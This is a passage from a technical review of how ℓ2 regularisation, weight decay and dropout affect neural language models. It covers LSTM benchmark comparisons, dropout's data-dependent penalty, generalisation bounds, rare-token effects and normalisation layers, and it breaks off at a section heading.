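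A tight compression bound may still explain little about the original network. Zhang and Louis examined an earlier version of the bound for image classifiers and found that the compressed network had a large training error, which rose towards its test error as they added data. The complexity term barely changed with the size of the training set and was similar for easy and hard datasets. The compressed network's errors therefore made up most of the bound, while the original network could fit its training data almost perfectly.

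## Recurrent language models: ℓ2 penalties compared with dropout

The claim that ℓ2 regularisation does not work for language models comes from experiments on LSTMs trained on small corpora. The penalty improved their predictions a little, and dropout improved them several times as much.

### Penn Treebank and WikiText-2

Wei and colleagues trained LSTMs on the Penn Treebank, a news corpus of 887,521 tokens, and WikiText-2, a corpus of 2,088,628 tokens from Wikipedia articles. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 30, for 150 epochs (passes through the text) on the Penn Treebank and 100 on WikiText-2. The table gives the best perplexity on validation data, which is held-out text used to choose settings. The drop in loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the unregularised perplexity to the perplexity in that row, in nats per token.

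| Training method | Penn Treebank perplexity | Drop in loss | WikiText-2 perplexity | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | – | 144.12 | – |
| Best ℓ2 penalty | 112.04 | 0.086 | 137.50 | 0.047 |
| Dropout | 73.76 | 0.505 | 90.97 | 0.460 |

The ℓ2 penalty achieved 17% of dropout's improvement on the Penn Treebank and 10% on WikiText-2. On the Penn Treebank, it raised the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens by 9%, while dropout raised it by 66%. On WikiText-2, the increases were 5% and 58%.

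The ℓ2 penalty lowered perplexity by 10.1 and 6.6 on these two corpora, gains that are small but probably not due to chance. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained their best models for the same corpora from different random starting points and concluded that a perplexity difference of 1.0 is statistically robust for models like theirs.

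Wei and colleagues tuned the penalty but fixed the dropout probability at 0.4, which should have favoured ℓ2. However, their "dropout" combines zeroing activations in the embedding, hidden and output layers with DropConnect, which zeroes randomly chosen weights.

The dropout runs also kept a default ℓ2 penalty with a coefficient of $1.2\times10^{-6}$. According to the paper's appendix, all these experiments used this default unless the penalty was tuned, so the "no regularisation" runs may have included it too. If they did, the table shows only the gain from replacing the default penalty with the best one, and the total effect of ℓ2 could be larger.

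The default weight decay has a larger effect than its small value suggests, because each update multiplies it by the learning rate of 30. Each step removes a fraction $30\times1.2\times10^{-6}=3.6\times10^{-5}$ of every weight. With 20 sequences of about 70 tokens per step, an epoch on the Penn Treebank has about 630 steps and removes 2.3% of each weight. Over 150 epochs, a weight with no gradient from the training loss would shrink to about 3% of its initial size.

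### Earlier results with recurrent networks

As early as 2010, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues reported in *Recurrent neural network based language model* that penalising large weights did not significantly improve their influential recurrent language model. Their networks did not overfit much, and they stopped training once the validation results stopped improving, so a penalty had little overfitting left to remove.

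*Regularization and nonlinearities for neural language models* (Pachitariu and Sahani, 2013) compares an ℓ1 penalty with dropout on the Penn Treebank. The model is a simplified recurrent network without activation functions, in which each hidden unit feeds back only to itself. Its test perplexity was 137 without regularisation, 125 with the ℓ1 penalty (a 0.09 nat drop in loss) and 109 with dropout (a 0.23 nat drop).

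They also tried fixing the ℓ2 norm of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Combined with dropout, this lowered perplexity further, from 109 to 102.5. Their explanation is that a unit with small input weights can reach large values only by building them up over many steps, which requires a strong connection to itself and so gives it a longer memory. The same constraint did not improve their ordinary recurrent network.

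The standard reference for LSTMs is *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014). Their best unregularised LSTM had a validation perplexity of 120.7 on the Penn Treebank, and their large LSTM with dropout reached 82.2, a drop in loss of 0.38 nats. The unregularised network had 200 units per layer and the large one had 1,500, because larger networks overfitted without dropout. Averaging the predictions of ten small unregularised LSTMs gave 83.5, slightly worse than the single large network with dropout.

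A comparison at a fixed model size gives a similar result. Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth (2016), in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss*, trained a single-layer LSTM with 256 units on the same corpus. Dropout on its input and output connections lowered validation perplexity from 130.0 to 94.1, a 0.32-nat reduction in cross-entropy.

### A smaller gap and a higher training loss

Wei and colleagues give only validation perplexities for their ℓ2 runs, so readers cannot tell whether the penalty failed to shrink the generalisation gap or shrank it but raised the training loss too much. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, report both training and validation perplexities for a related penalty.

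They started with the small unregularised LSTM of Zaremba and colleagues, inserted an extra matrix $P$ just before the output layer, and added $0.15\,\|P\|_2$ to the training loss. The norm is not squared, and they do not say whether it is the spectral or the Frobenius norm. In some models they also tied the embeddings, using one matrix both to represent input words and to score output words. The table compares these models with two large LSTMs that use dropout. The one in the last row uses variational dropout, which sets the same activations to zero throughout a sequence.

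| Model on the Penn Treebank | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 37.99 | 120.70 | 1.16 |
| Small LSTM, tied | 36.46 | 117.57 | 1.17 |
| Small LSTM, tied, penalty on $P$ | 53.52 | 104.90 | 0.67 |
| Large LSTM, dropout | 37.87 | 82.20 | 0.77 |
| Large LSTM, variational dropout and weight decay | 24.32 | 78.19 | 1.17 |

Adding the penalised matrix to the tied model shrank the gap by 0.50 nats, much as the theory suggests. But the training loss rose by 0.38 nats, so the net improvement was only 0.11 nats.

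The penalised model has the smallest gap in the table, but both dropout models predict new text much better. The model in the last row has about the same gap as the unregularised ones, but its validation loss is at least 0.4 nats lower because it fits the training text better. Dropout helps here by making a much larger network usable. If the training perplexities of the dropout models were recorded with dropout switched on, their true training losses are lower and their gaps are larger than those in the table.

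The penalised model's perplexity of 104.90 is also better than the 112.04 that Wei and colleagues obtained with their best ℓ2 penalty on a larger LSTM, although tying the embeddings and adding the extra matrix also contributed. The penalised matrix did not help consistently. With untied embeddings, it lowered the small LSTM's perplexity on the Penn Treebank only to 116.09, and on a corpus of BBC news it raised perplexity from 103.69 to 104.90. Press and Wolf also found that it did not help the large LSTM with dropout.

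### ℓ2 on top of dropout

A penalty that does little alone may still be useful when combined with dropout. The best evidence comes from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017), which introduced the AWD-LSTM, the model on which Wei and colleagues based theirs. The AWD-LSTM has three layers and uses weight decay, DropConnect on the recurrent matrices, and dropout in several other places. Its optimiser is a form of stochastic gradient descent that averages the weights from the later part of training.

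The full model reached validation perplexities of 60.0 on the Penn Treebank and 68.6 on WikiText-2. Merity and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The table shows the resulting increases in loss, calculated from the perplexities.

| Component removed | Penn Treebank perplexity | Rise in loss | WikiText-2 perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DropConnect on recurrent matrices | 71.1 | 0.170 | 78.4 | 0.134 |
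| Dropout of whole words | 65.1 | 0.082 | 71.1 | 0.036 |
| Weight decay | 63.7 | 0.060 | 71.9 | 0.047 |
| Penalties on activations | 62.7 | 0.044 | 73.2 | 0.065 |

Weight decay contributed about as much on top of dropout as the tuned ℓ2 penalty did without dropout. On WikiText-2, removing weight decay hurt performance more than removing the dropout of whole words. Merity and colleagues chose their settings by trial and error and do not report retuning the rest of the model after each removal, so a little more dropout might have made up for some of the missing weight decay.

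Other recurrent models give less support to combining dropout with weight decay. Press and Wolf trained the large variational-dropout LSTM with tied embeddings, and it did slightly better without weight decay than with it. In *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016), a model with heavy dropout improved when its weight decay coefficient fell from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$. But at the learning rate of 0.2, even the larger coefficient removes only about 0.003% of each weight per epoch, so both settings apply almost no decay and the improvement may be due to chance.

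Melis and colleagues used an automatic tuner to choose the weight decay together with the learning rate and several dropout rates. Their LSTMs reached perplexities of 60.9 on the Penn Treebank and 69.1 on WikiText-2, close to the AWD-LSTM. They did not test the models without weight decay, so we don't know how much it contributed to these results.

There is also a theoretical reason to use both. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) derives variational dropout by treating the weights as random, with a normal prior centred on zero. The training objective includes a term that keeps the weights' distribution close to the prior. This term is approximately an ℓ2 penalty, so the method includes both dropout and ℓ2 regularisation.

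### Small recurrent weights and lost memory

An ℓ2 penalty can weaken the influence of early tokens in a simple recurrent network, a problem that linear models don't have. The penalty shrinks the recurrent matrix $U$, and if the spectral norm $\|U\|$ is below 1, the influence of early tokens fades (see the section on sequence models). With a norm of 0.9, at most 2.5% of that influence remains after 35 steps.

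The gradient passes backwards through the same repeated multiplications by $U$. An error at step 35 therefore barely affects how the network processes the first token, so the network cannot learn to store what it will need later. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analyse these vanishing gradients in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. They state their condition for vanishing in terms of the largest eigenvalue of $U$, but the inequality in their proof needs the spectral norm, which can be larger.

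They point out that an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty on the recurrent weights can keep a network permanently in this state. The penalty prevents gradients from exploding, but any information in the hidden state then decays exponentially. Errors and useful information pass through the same matrix, so a small $\|U\|$ both tightens the bounds for recurrent networks and shortens their memory.

Pascanu and colleagues tried to counter this memory loss with a penalty that encourages the error signal to keep its norm as it travels back through the sequence. On Penn Treebank characters, the penalty lowered the test loss for predicting the next character only from 1.42 to 1.41 bits. For predicting the fifth character ahead, which they expected to depend more on long-range information, the loss fell from 3.89 to 3.74 bits. The tiny gain in next-character prediction suggests that memory loss alone may not explain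 the poor results of ℓ2 regularisation.

LSTMs avoid much of the problem. Write $c_t$ for the stored memory, $g_t$ for the forget gate, $r_t$ for the input gate and $\tilde c_t$ for the new content. The update is

$$c_t=g_t\odot c_{t-1}+r_t\odot\tilde c_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The old memory is multiplied by the forget gate and not by a recurrent matrix, so it can survive even if the recurrent matrices are small. In the original LSTM the factor on the old memory was fixed at 1, which put it beyond the reach of any penalty.

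In later LSTMs a penalty can still act on memory indirectly, because weights determine the forget gate. The gate is a sigmoid function of a score, so if all weights and biases shrink to zero, the gate is 1/2 and the memory halves at every step. A milder penalty does much less harm. To retain half of a stored value after 35 steps, a single linear unit needs a recurrent weight of 0.98, and an LSTM cell needs a forget gate of 0.98, which corresponds to a score of 3.9. If a penalty lowers both the weight and the score by 10%, the linear unit retains 1.3% of the value and the LSTM cell retains 36%. A bias exempt from the penalty could keep the gate open by itself.

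Dropout can also destroy an LSTM's memory. Semeniuta and colleagues examined an earlier method that applies dropout directly to the memory. At test time, this method multiplies the memory at every step by the share of units kept, say 0.5, so old information disappears exponentially. They trained an LSTM with this method to report the order of two symbols in a sequence of 15. With the same units dropped throughout each sequence, it classified every training sequence correctly but only 25% of the test sequences, which is chance level.

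Zaremba and colleagues had avoided this by applying dropout only to the connections between layers. In a network with $L$ layers, information then passes through dropout $L+1$ times, regardless of how many tokens separate its arrival from its use. Semeniuta and colleagues instead drop parts of the new content $\tilde c_t$, and Merity and colleagues drop recurrent weights. By 2020, researchers had spent several years working out where to apply dropout in an LSTM. Wei and colleagues compared the resulting method with an ℓ2 penalty that had one coefficient to tune.

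### How far the result reaches

Overfitting is severe in these experiments. The AWD-LSTM for the Penn Treebank has 24 million weights, or about 27 for every training token, and it is trained on each token hundreds of times. Even dropout helps less when there is more text, and Pachitariu and Sahani found that it no longer helped on 15.3 million words of Wikipedia.

Wei and colleagues also trained Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information from one segment of text to the next, on the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103. Dropout lowered its validation perplexity from 29.45 to 23.39. This is a 0.23 nat reduction in loss, less than half the gain on the Penn Treebank. They report no ℓ2 result for this model, so their evidence against ℓ2 covers only LSTMs trained with stochastic gradient descent. Later work found that strong weight decay helps transformers trained repeatedly on the same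 text.

Even for LSTMs, ℓ2 regularisation may be able to do better than the paper's best result. The paper's description of the experiments gives neither the range of coefficients tried nor the one selected. The experiments also used a learning rate and other settings designed for dropout, and a model with only an ℓ2 penalty might do better with a smaller network or a different learning rate.

A better search is unlikely to close the gap to dropout, though. On the Penn Treebank, the ℓ2 model would need to lower its loss by another 0.42 nats, almost five times the improvement from tuning. On WikiText-2, it would need another 0.41 nats, almost nine times the improvement. "Does not work" is therefore fair only if it means that ℓ2 regularisation is no substitute for dropout in these LSTMs, because the penalty still lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.09 nats without dropout, and weight decay lowered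 it by about 0.05 nats in the AWD-LSTM, which already used dropout.

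## Why a penalty that depends on the data does better than ℓ2

An ℓ2 penalty on a weight of 0.5 is the same whether the model uses the weight on every token or on one token in a million. Dropout also acts approximately as a penalty on squared weights, but the penalty's strength depends on the activations each weight multiplies and on how certain the model's predictions are. In Wei and colleagues' Penn Treebank experiments, this dependence accounts for about two thirds of dropout's advantage over ℓ2. The rest comes from the random noise dropout adds to the gradients.

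### Dropout in logistic regression

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for logistic regression and related models, with dropout acting on the input features. The random factor on each feature, which is either 0 or $1/(1-q)$, has mean 1 and variance

$$q\cdot1+(1-q)\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2=\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is 2/3 for $q=0.4$. In linear regression only this variance matters. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) shows that Gaussian factors with the same mean and variance give the same penalty.

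The noise in the features adds noise to the model's output $\langle w,x\rangle$. This output noise has mean zero and variance $\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_jx_j^2w_j^2$. Because the logistic loss curves upwards, the noise raises the average loss, by about half the curvature times the variance. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. Over $n$ examples, dropout therefore adds approximately

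$$R(w)=\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\sum_jx_{ij}^2w_j^2$$

to the total training loss. This is an ℓ2 penalty with a separate coefficient for each weight. The coefficient for $w_j$ adds up $p_i(1-p_i)x_{ij}^2$ over the examples, so examples in which feature $j$ is zero contribute nothing.

Suppose one feature equals 1 in all 10,000 training examples, and the model typically gives each class a probability of 50%. Its sum is $10{,}000\times0.25=2{,}500$. Another feature equals 1 in only 100 examples, but the model is 95% certain on each. Its sum is $100\times0.0475=4.75$. Dropout therefore penalises the first squared weight about 530 times as strongly as the second, whereas ℓ2 penalises them equally. The second feature could be a word such as "unwatchable" in a film review, which is rare but usually means the review is negative.

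To test this, Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They scaled the features to have the same expected mean square so that dropout could not do better just by correcting for differences in scale. With 75 training examples and the best settings for each method, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had some useful features active, compared with 66% for ℓ2. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%.

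The weight on a rare, informative feature avoids most of the penalty only if the model's predictions are confident when the feature is active, which may require several features to support the same prediction. Because $R(w)$ does not depend on the labels, a model can also lower its penalty by making confident but wrong predictions, which the ordinary training loss has to prevent.

### The same calculation inside a neural network

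Wei and colleagues extended the calculation to hidden layers. Let $h$ be the activations of one layer, and let $F$ be the part of the network that turns them into scores. Dropout changes activation $k$ by $\Delta_k=\xi_kh_k$, where the $\xi_k$ are independent with mean zero and variance $q/(1-q)$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(F(h+\Delta))\approx\ell(F(h))+g^\top\Delta+\frac12\Delta^\top D\Delta,$$

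where $g$ contains the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations and $D$ the second derivatives. Averaging over the random choices of dropout removes the linear term. It also removes every product of two different $\Delta_k$, because they are independent. The average increase in the loss is therefore about

$$\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_kD_{kk}h_k^2.$$

The paper prints the variance as $q/(q-1)$, which would be negative.

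The chain rule splits $D$ into two parts:

$$D=J^\top H_{\text{out}}J+M.$$

The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations, and $H_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ is the loss Hessian. The remainder $M$ comes from the curvature of the network itself. It can be negative, in which case it would reward instability, so Wei and colleagues leave it out. Without the constant factor, and with dropout in several layers, their penalty for one example is

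$$R=\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_kh_k^2\,J_k^\top H_{\text{out}}J_k.$$

Here $J_k$ is the column of $J$ that describes how activation $k$ affects all the scores. An activation adds a lot to the penalty if it is large and strongly affects scores that the loss is sensitive to.

ℓ2 regularisation is a special case. In the output layer, the scores are $Wh$ and the Jacobian is $W$. If $H_{\text{out}}$ were the identity matrix and all activations had the same mean square, the average penalty would be a multiple of the sum of squared entries of $W$.

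A Taylor expansion is normally reliable only for small changes, but dropout sets some activations to zero and, at $q=0.5$, doubles the others. The approximation can still work because the next layer adds up many activations, and much of the noise cancels. With 400 equal activations and equal weights, dropout at $q=0.5$ typically changes the sum by only 5%. Wei and colleagues checked the approximation on an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank with that dropout rate. Dropout raised the model's average training loss by 0.053 nats, and the approximate penalty accounted for more than 80% of the increase.

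### Which predictions the penalty keeps stable

Suppose that a disturbance changes the scores by a vector $v$. The loss Hessian turns it into

$$v^\top H_{\text{out}}v=\sum_kp_kv_k^2-\Big(\sum_kp_kv_k\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the changes when the model's own probabilities weight the tokens. Raising every score by the same amount adds nothing to the penalty, since it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

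The diagonal entries of the Hessian are $p_k(1-p_k)$. This table gives them for an uncertain prediction and a confident one, with a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Predicted probabilities | Diagonal entries | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.21, 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0196, 0.0099, 0.0099 | 0.039 |

Independent random changes of the same size in all three scores therefore add about 16 times as much to the penalty when the prediction is uncertain as when it is confident.

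The penalty also treats tokens within a single prediction differently. After "The minister resigned on", a model may give similar probabilities to several days of the week, and the penalty limits how much small disturbances change the relative scores of those days. It hardly limits changes in the score of "giraffe", because a token with a probability of one in a million has a diagonal entry of about one in a million.

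### Removing the loss Hessian

The loss Hessian is essential to the penalty's success. Wei and colleagues tested two replacements for it in LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank. One was the identity matrix, which gives every token's score the same weight. The other was the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, $(p-e_y)(p-e_y)^\top$, which resembles the Hessian when the model confidently predicts the right token. The table gives the best validation perplexities. The best ℓ2 penalty reached 112.04, and dropout reached 73.76.

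| Matrix in the penalty | Penalty alone | Penalty and gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 108.76 | – |
| Outer product of the loss gradient | 84.06 | 79.54 |
| Loss Hessian | 84.52 | 72.99 |

Even with the identity matrix, the penalty depends on the data through the activations and the Jacobian, but it barely improves on ℓ2, so dependence on the data is not enough by itself. The identity matrix weights the thousands of tokens that are implausible in a given context as heavily as the few plausible ones. Tuning the coefficient scales the whole penalty, so it cannot shift weight towards the plausible tokens.

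If anything, the comparison favours the alternatives, because Wei and colleagues tuned the coefficients for ℓ2 and for both replacement matrices but took the coefficient for their own penalty from the dropout rate. They set it to $q/(1-q)=2/3$, which is twice the value the Taylor expansion gives. Tuning it might have lowered the perplexity further.

On WikiText-2, the penalty alone reached a perplexity of 92.26, close to dropout's 90.97. Computing the full Jacobian at every step is impractical for a large vocabulary, so Wei and colleagues sample a token from the model's predictions and use the gradient of the loss for that token. On average, the outer product of this gradient with itself equals the loss Hessian. Even with this shortcut, training took about three times as long as with dropout.

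### Noise in the gradients

The linear term $g^\top\Delta$ disappears from the average loss, but it still affects individual training steps. Dropout removes a random set of activations at each step, so the gradient differs from its average. The penalty describes only the change in the average loss, not these fluctuations.

To isolate the effect of the gradient noise from dropout, Wei and colleagues averaged the gradient over $k$ independent dropout masks for each example. This leaves the training objective unchanged but divides the variance due to dropout by $k$. Validation perplexity got worse as $k$ increased, which suggests that the noise itself helps, apart from dropout's effect on the objective. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity rose from 73.76 with one mask to 83.82 with eight and 89.12 with 32. On WikiText-2, it rose from 90.97 to 95.91 and 98.10.

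They then put the noise back by computing the gradient of $g^\top\Delta$ with respect to the weights, using fresh random signs, and adding it to the averaged gradient with the right variance. With eight choices, this restored the perplexity to 74.49 on the Penn Treebank and 90.87 on WikiText-2. Adding the same kind of noise to the explicit penalty gave 72.99 and 84.57, slightly better than dropout on the first corpus and clearly better on the second.

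It is less clear why the noise helps. The noise is large where small changes in the activations change the loss a lot, so it may push training towards weights that make the loss less sensitive to such changes. Wei and colleagues cite earlier heuristic arguments of this kind but leave a precise explanation to future work.

The benefit also depends on the amount of text. For Transformer-XL on the full WikiText-103 corpus, averaging over two choices of dropout lowered perplexity slightly, from 23.39 to 23.13. On a fifth of the corpus, averaging over two made no difference, and averaging over four raised perplexity from 46.05 to 47.40. On the full corpus, the penalty by itself lowered perplexity to 24.12, from 29.45 without regularisation.

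### A bound in which loss derivatives multiply the norm

Wei and colleagues also proved a generalisation bound that depends on the derivatives of the loss. It covers linear models with cross-entropy loss, whose scores are $Wx$. Let $L(W)$ and $\hat L(W)$ be the expected and training loss after capping the loss at $b$, and suppose that the ℓ2 norms of the tokens' weight vectors add up to at most $A$. The bound uses two averages over the training data:

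- $\mu$, the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the scores
- $\nu$, the average sum of the loss Hessian's diagonal entries

With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $\theta=\ln^3(nV)\max_i\|x_i\|_2^2$, the theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all $W$ within the limit. Up to constant factors, $L(W)-1.01\,\hat L(W)$ is at most

$$\frac{(A\mu)^{2/3}(b\theta)^{1/3}}{n^{1/3}}+A\sqrt{\frac{b\nu\theta}{n}}+\frac{bA^2\theta}{n\left(1+\ln^2\frac{bA^2\theta}{\nu n}\right)}+\frac{b\,(\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln n)}{n}.$$

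The bound still contains the norm limit $A$, but its first two terms multiply $A$ by a derivative. For example, with $A=100$, $b=10$ and a million examples, these terms are 0.37 and 0.22, ignoring constants and logarithms, if the model always splits its probability evenly between the correct token and one other. If it always gives the correct token 99% and the other 1%, they fall to 0.03 and 0.04, even though the norm limit is the same.

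The proof replaces the loss on each example with roughly the worst loss that a change of relative size $\sigma$ in the scores could cause. A larger $\sigma$ makes the class of functions simpler, which reduces a complexity term of order $bA^2\ln^3(nV)/(\sigma^2n)$, but it also raises this loss by about $\mu\sigma$ times the input norm when the gradient dominates. Choosing $\sigma$ to balance the two effects gives the first term of the bound, with its unusual exponents of 2/3 and 1/3.

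The third term grows with $A^2$, but the Hessian can cancel even this growth. If the inputs form a few tight clusters, one for each class that occurs, larger weights can make the predictions more confident, and $\nu$ then shrinks exponentially as the norm grows. The squared logarithm in the denominator grows like the square of the norm, so the third term stops depending on the norm. Wei and colleagues estimate that this term is of order $b\,m^2\ln^3(nV)/n$ when the data contain $m$ classes. Large weights can therefore generalise well if they make the model confidently right on the training data.

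The improvement is only partial for text, because many next tokens are unpredictable. If the model predicts half the tokens with certainty and spreads its probability widely on the rest, $\nu$ is close to 0.5. The second term is then only about 29% smaller than at $\nu=1$. Halving the first term takes eight times as many examples at a fixed $\mu$. In the numerical example above, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would make $\theta$ about 12,000, which would multiply the second term by about 110. The theorem supports the form of the dropout penalty, but it does not give a useful guarantee for a language model.

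### Measured Jacobians in deep networks

For deep networks, other bounds replace the worst-case product of spectral norms with sensitivities measured on the training data. Jacobian norms on real inputs can be far smaller than this product, because the disturbances that reach a layer need not point in the direction it stretches most.

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses this stability to compress a trained network. If noise inside the network barely changes its outputs, a projection can replace its weight matrices with ones that take fewer numbers to describe, with little loss of accuracy. The resulting bound depends on the size of this shorter description, but it covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to the original network.

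In *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, Wei and Ma (2019) add terms containing products of the network's Jacobians to the loss. Their generalisation argument, which does not use compression, requires a loss that changes at a limited rate, and they prove that the augmented loss does.

These bounds support keeping the Jacobians small on the training data, but they do not weight the Jacobians by the loss Hessian. Neither does the identity-matrix version of the penalty, which did little better than ℓ2 on the Penn Treebank. The theorem for linear models includes the loss derivatives, but those models have no hidden layers.

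### Rare tokens

Language models have an extreme version of the rare-feature problem. A few tokens make up much of any text, and most of the vocabulary is rare. Each token has its own input vector, which receives a gradient only when the token appears, but weight decay shrinks the vector at every step. If each step removes 0.01% of every weight, the input vector of a token that appears once in 10,000 steps shrinks by 63% between appearances.

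An ℓ2 penalty in effect becomes stronger as a token becomes rarer. Let $f$ be the share of training positions at which a token occurs, $u$ its input vector and $\ell_u$ the average loss at positions that depend on it. The part of the objective that involves $u$ is then roughly

$$f\,\ell_u(u)+\frac\lambda2\|u\|_2^2.$$

Dividing the objective for a token by its frequency $f$ gives an effective ℓ2 coefficient of $\lambda/f$, which is 1,000 times larger for a token that is 1,000 times rarer. Dropout on the input vectors adds its penalty only where the token occurs, so the objective becomes $f(\ell_u(u)+R_u(u))$, where $R_u$ is the average penalty at those positions. Because $f$ multiplies both terms, it doesn't affect the balance between fit and penalty.

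Similarly, in the output layer, dropout's penalty on a token's weights depends on the average of $p_k(1-p_k)$. This is at most the average probability the model gives the token, which should be close to the token's frequency.

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) tested how weight decay affects rare tokens. They trained transformers with 270 million to 3 billion weights on IMDB film reviews, using AdamW, a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens and five random seeds. Training ran for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 64, which is about 26 passes through the 25,000 reviews. They compared the ordinary training loss with a token-balanced loss, which averages over each token's occurrences and then over the vocabulary, so that rare and common tokens count equally.

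| Weight decay coefficient | Ordinary training loss | Token-balanced training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At the highest coefficient in the table, the ordinary loss is a third higher than without weight decay, and the token-balanced loss is two and a half times as high. At 0.1, they rise by only 0.001 and 0.004 nats respectively. The learning rate was low, peaking at 0.00005, so even a coefficient of 1.0 would shrink a weight that received no gradient by only about 22% over the whole run, and 0.1 would shrink it by 2.5%.

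Pinto and colleagues also explain the effect with a simplified model, in which training can set each context's representation to any value. Under ℓ2 penalties on the representations and the output weights, with coefficients $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_W$, the best solution ignores every token that occurs no more than about $\lambda_W\lambda_HN^2$ times in $N$ training positions. With a million positions and both coefficients at $10^{-5}$, it ignores tokens that occur up to about 100 times. The theorem requires the representations to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, which is rarely true of language models.

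The experiment measured loss only on the training text, which the models had almost memorised. A loss of 0.051 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 1.05. The results therefore show that weight decay makes rare tokens harder to memorise, which is partly what a regulariser is for. Testing whether it also makes them harder to predict in new text would require the same comparison on held-out reviews.

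The optimiser can be a bigger problem for rare tokens than weight decay. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) points out that a token's output score gets a large upward gradient when the token appears and small downward ones when it doesn't. Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, which shrinks the upward push and enlarges the downward ones that come long afterwards. The resulting bias remains no matter how small the learning rate is.

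Kar trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities, in batches of 256. With Adam in a common setting, tokens expected less than once in 20 batches typically received about 7% of the probability that their frequency warranted. Adding a weight decay of 0.1 raised this to 11%, perhaps because it pulled very low scores back towards the others, and lowered the test loss from 3.60 to 3.56 nats. Having Adam average past gradient sizes over more steps almost removed the bias against rare tokens. Pretraining batches usually contain millions of tokens, so the bias there should affect only extremely rare tokens.

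Developers can also exempt the input vectors from weight decay, as the developers of the open language model OLMo 2 did to make training more stable. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) tested this in small transformers trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The exemption lowered the held-out loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats. With decay, the vectors of tokens that never occurred shrank to zero. The experiment did not separate rare tokens from common ones, so the gain may have causes other than protecting the vectors of rare tokens.

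Exempting the input vectors from decay makes it harder to give the model a new vocabulary later. Without decay, the vectors keep growing, so updates of a fixed size change them proportionally less. Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced the token vectors in saved versions of a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and retrained them for 300 steps. Compared with the version saved after 40,000 steps of pretraining, the loss was 0.11 nats higher for the version saved after 100,000 steps and 0.22 nats higher for the one saved after 300,000. The later versions no longer did worse when the learning rate was proportional to the size of the old vectors and the new vectors started as a random reassignment of the old ones.

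## What weight decay does in a transformer trained in a single pass

Developers usually train a large language model on so much text that they use each token only about once. The model then has little opportunity to overfit, but developers still use weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a coefficient of $\lambda=0.1$ as a kind of default. In this setting, weight decay mainly affects optimisation by controlling how quickly the weights change direction and how long an old update keeps its influence. The size of the weights is also a poor guide to what the network computes, because normalisation layers can cancel its effect.

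### Weights whose size makes no difference

A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard size. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalisation, which is more common in transformers, uses the mean and standard deviation of all the units in a layer for a single input.

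When a normalisation layer directly follows a multiplication by weights $w$, doubling $w$ doubles the activations, their mean and their standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Such weights are called scale-invariant because the loss satisfies $L(cw)=L(w)$ for every positive $c$, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With layer normalisation, this holds only if the whole matrix is scaled by the same factor.

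An ℓ2 penalty cannot make a scale-invariant layer simpler, as van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Dividing the layer's weights by 10 divides the penalty by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged, so the penalty pushes the weights to be ever smaller without favouring any function over another.

Dividing by the margin removes the effect of scale from the norm bounds for ReLU networks. It does not do so for scale-invariant layers, because rescaling such a layer changes its norm but not the margins. A bound for a normalised network therefore has to measure the weights after normalisation. This is easy with batch normalisation, because the standard deviation is fixed after training and can be folded into the weight matrix. Weight decay acts on the original matrix, and shrinking that matrix leaves the folded matrix unchanged.

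### How decay balances growth

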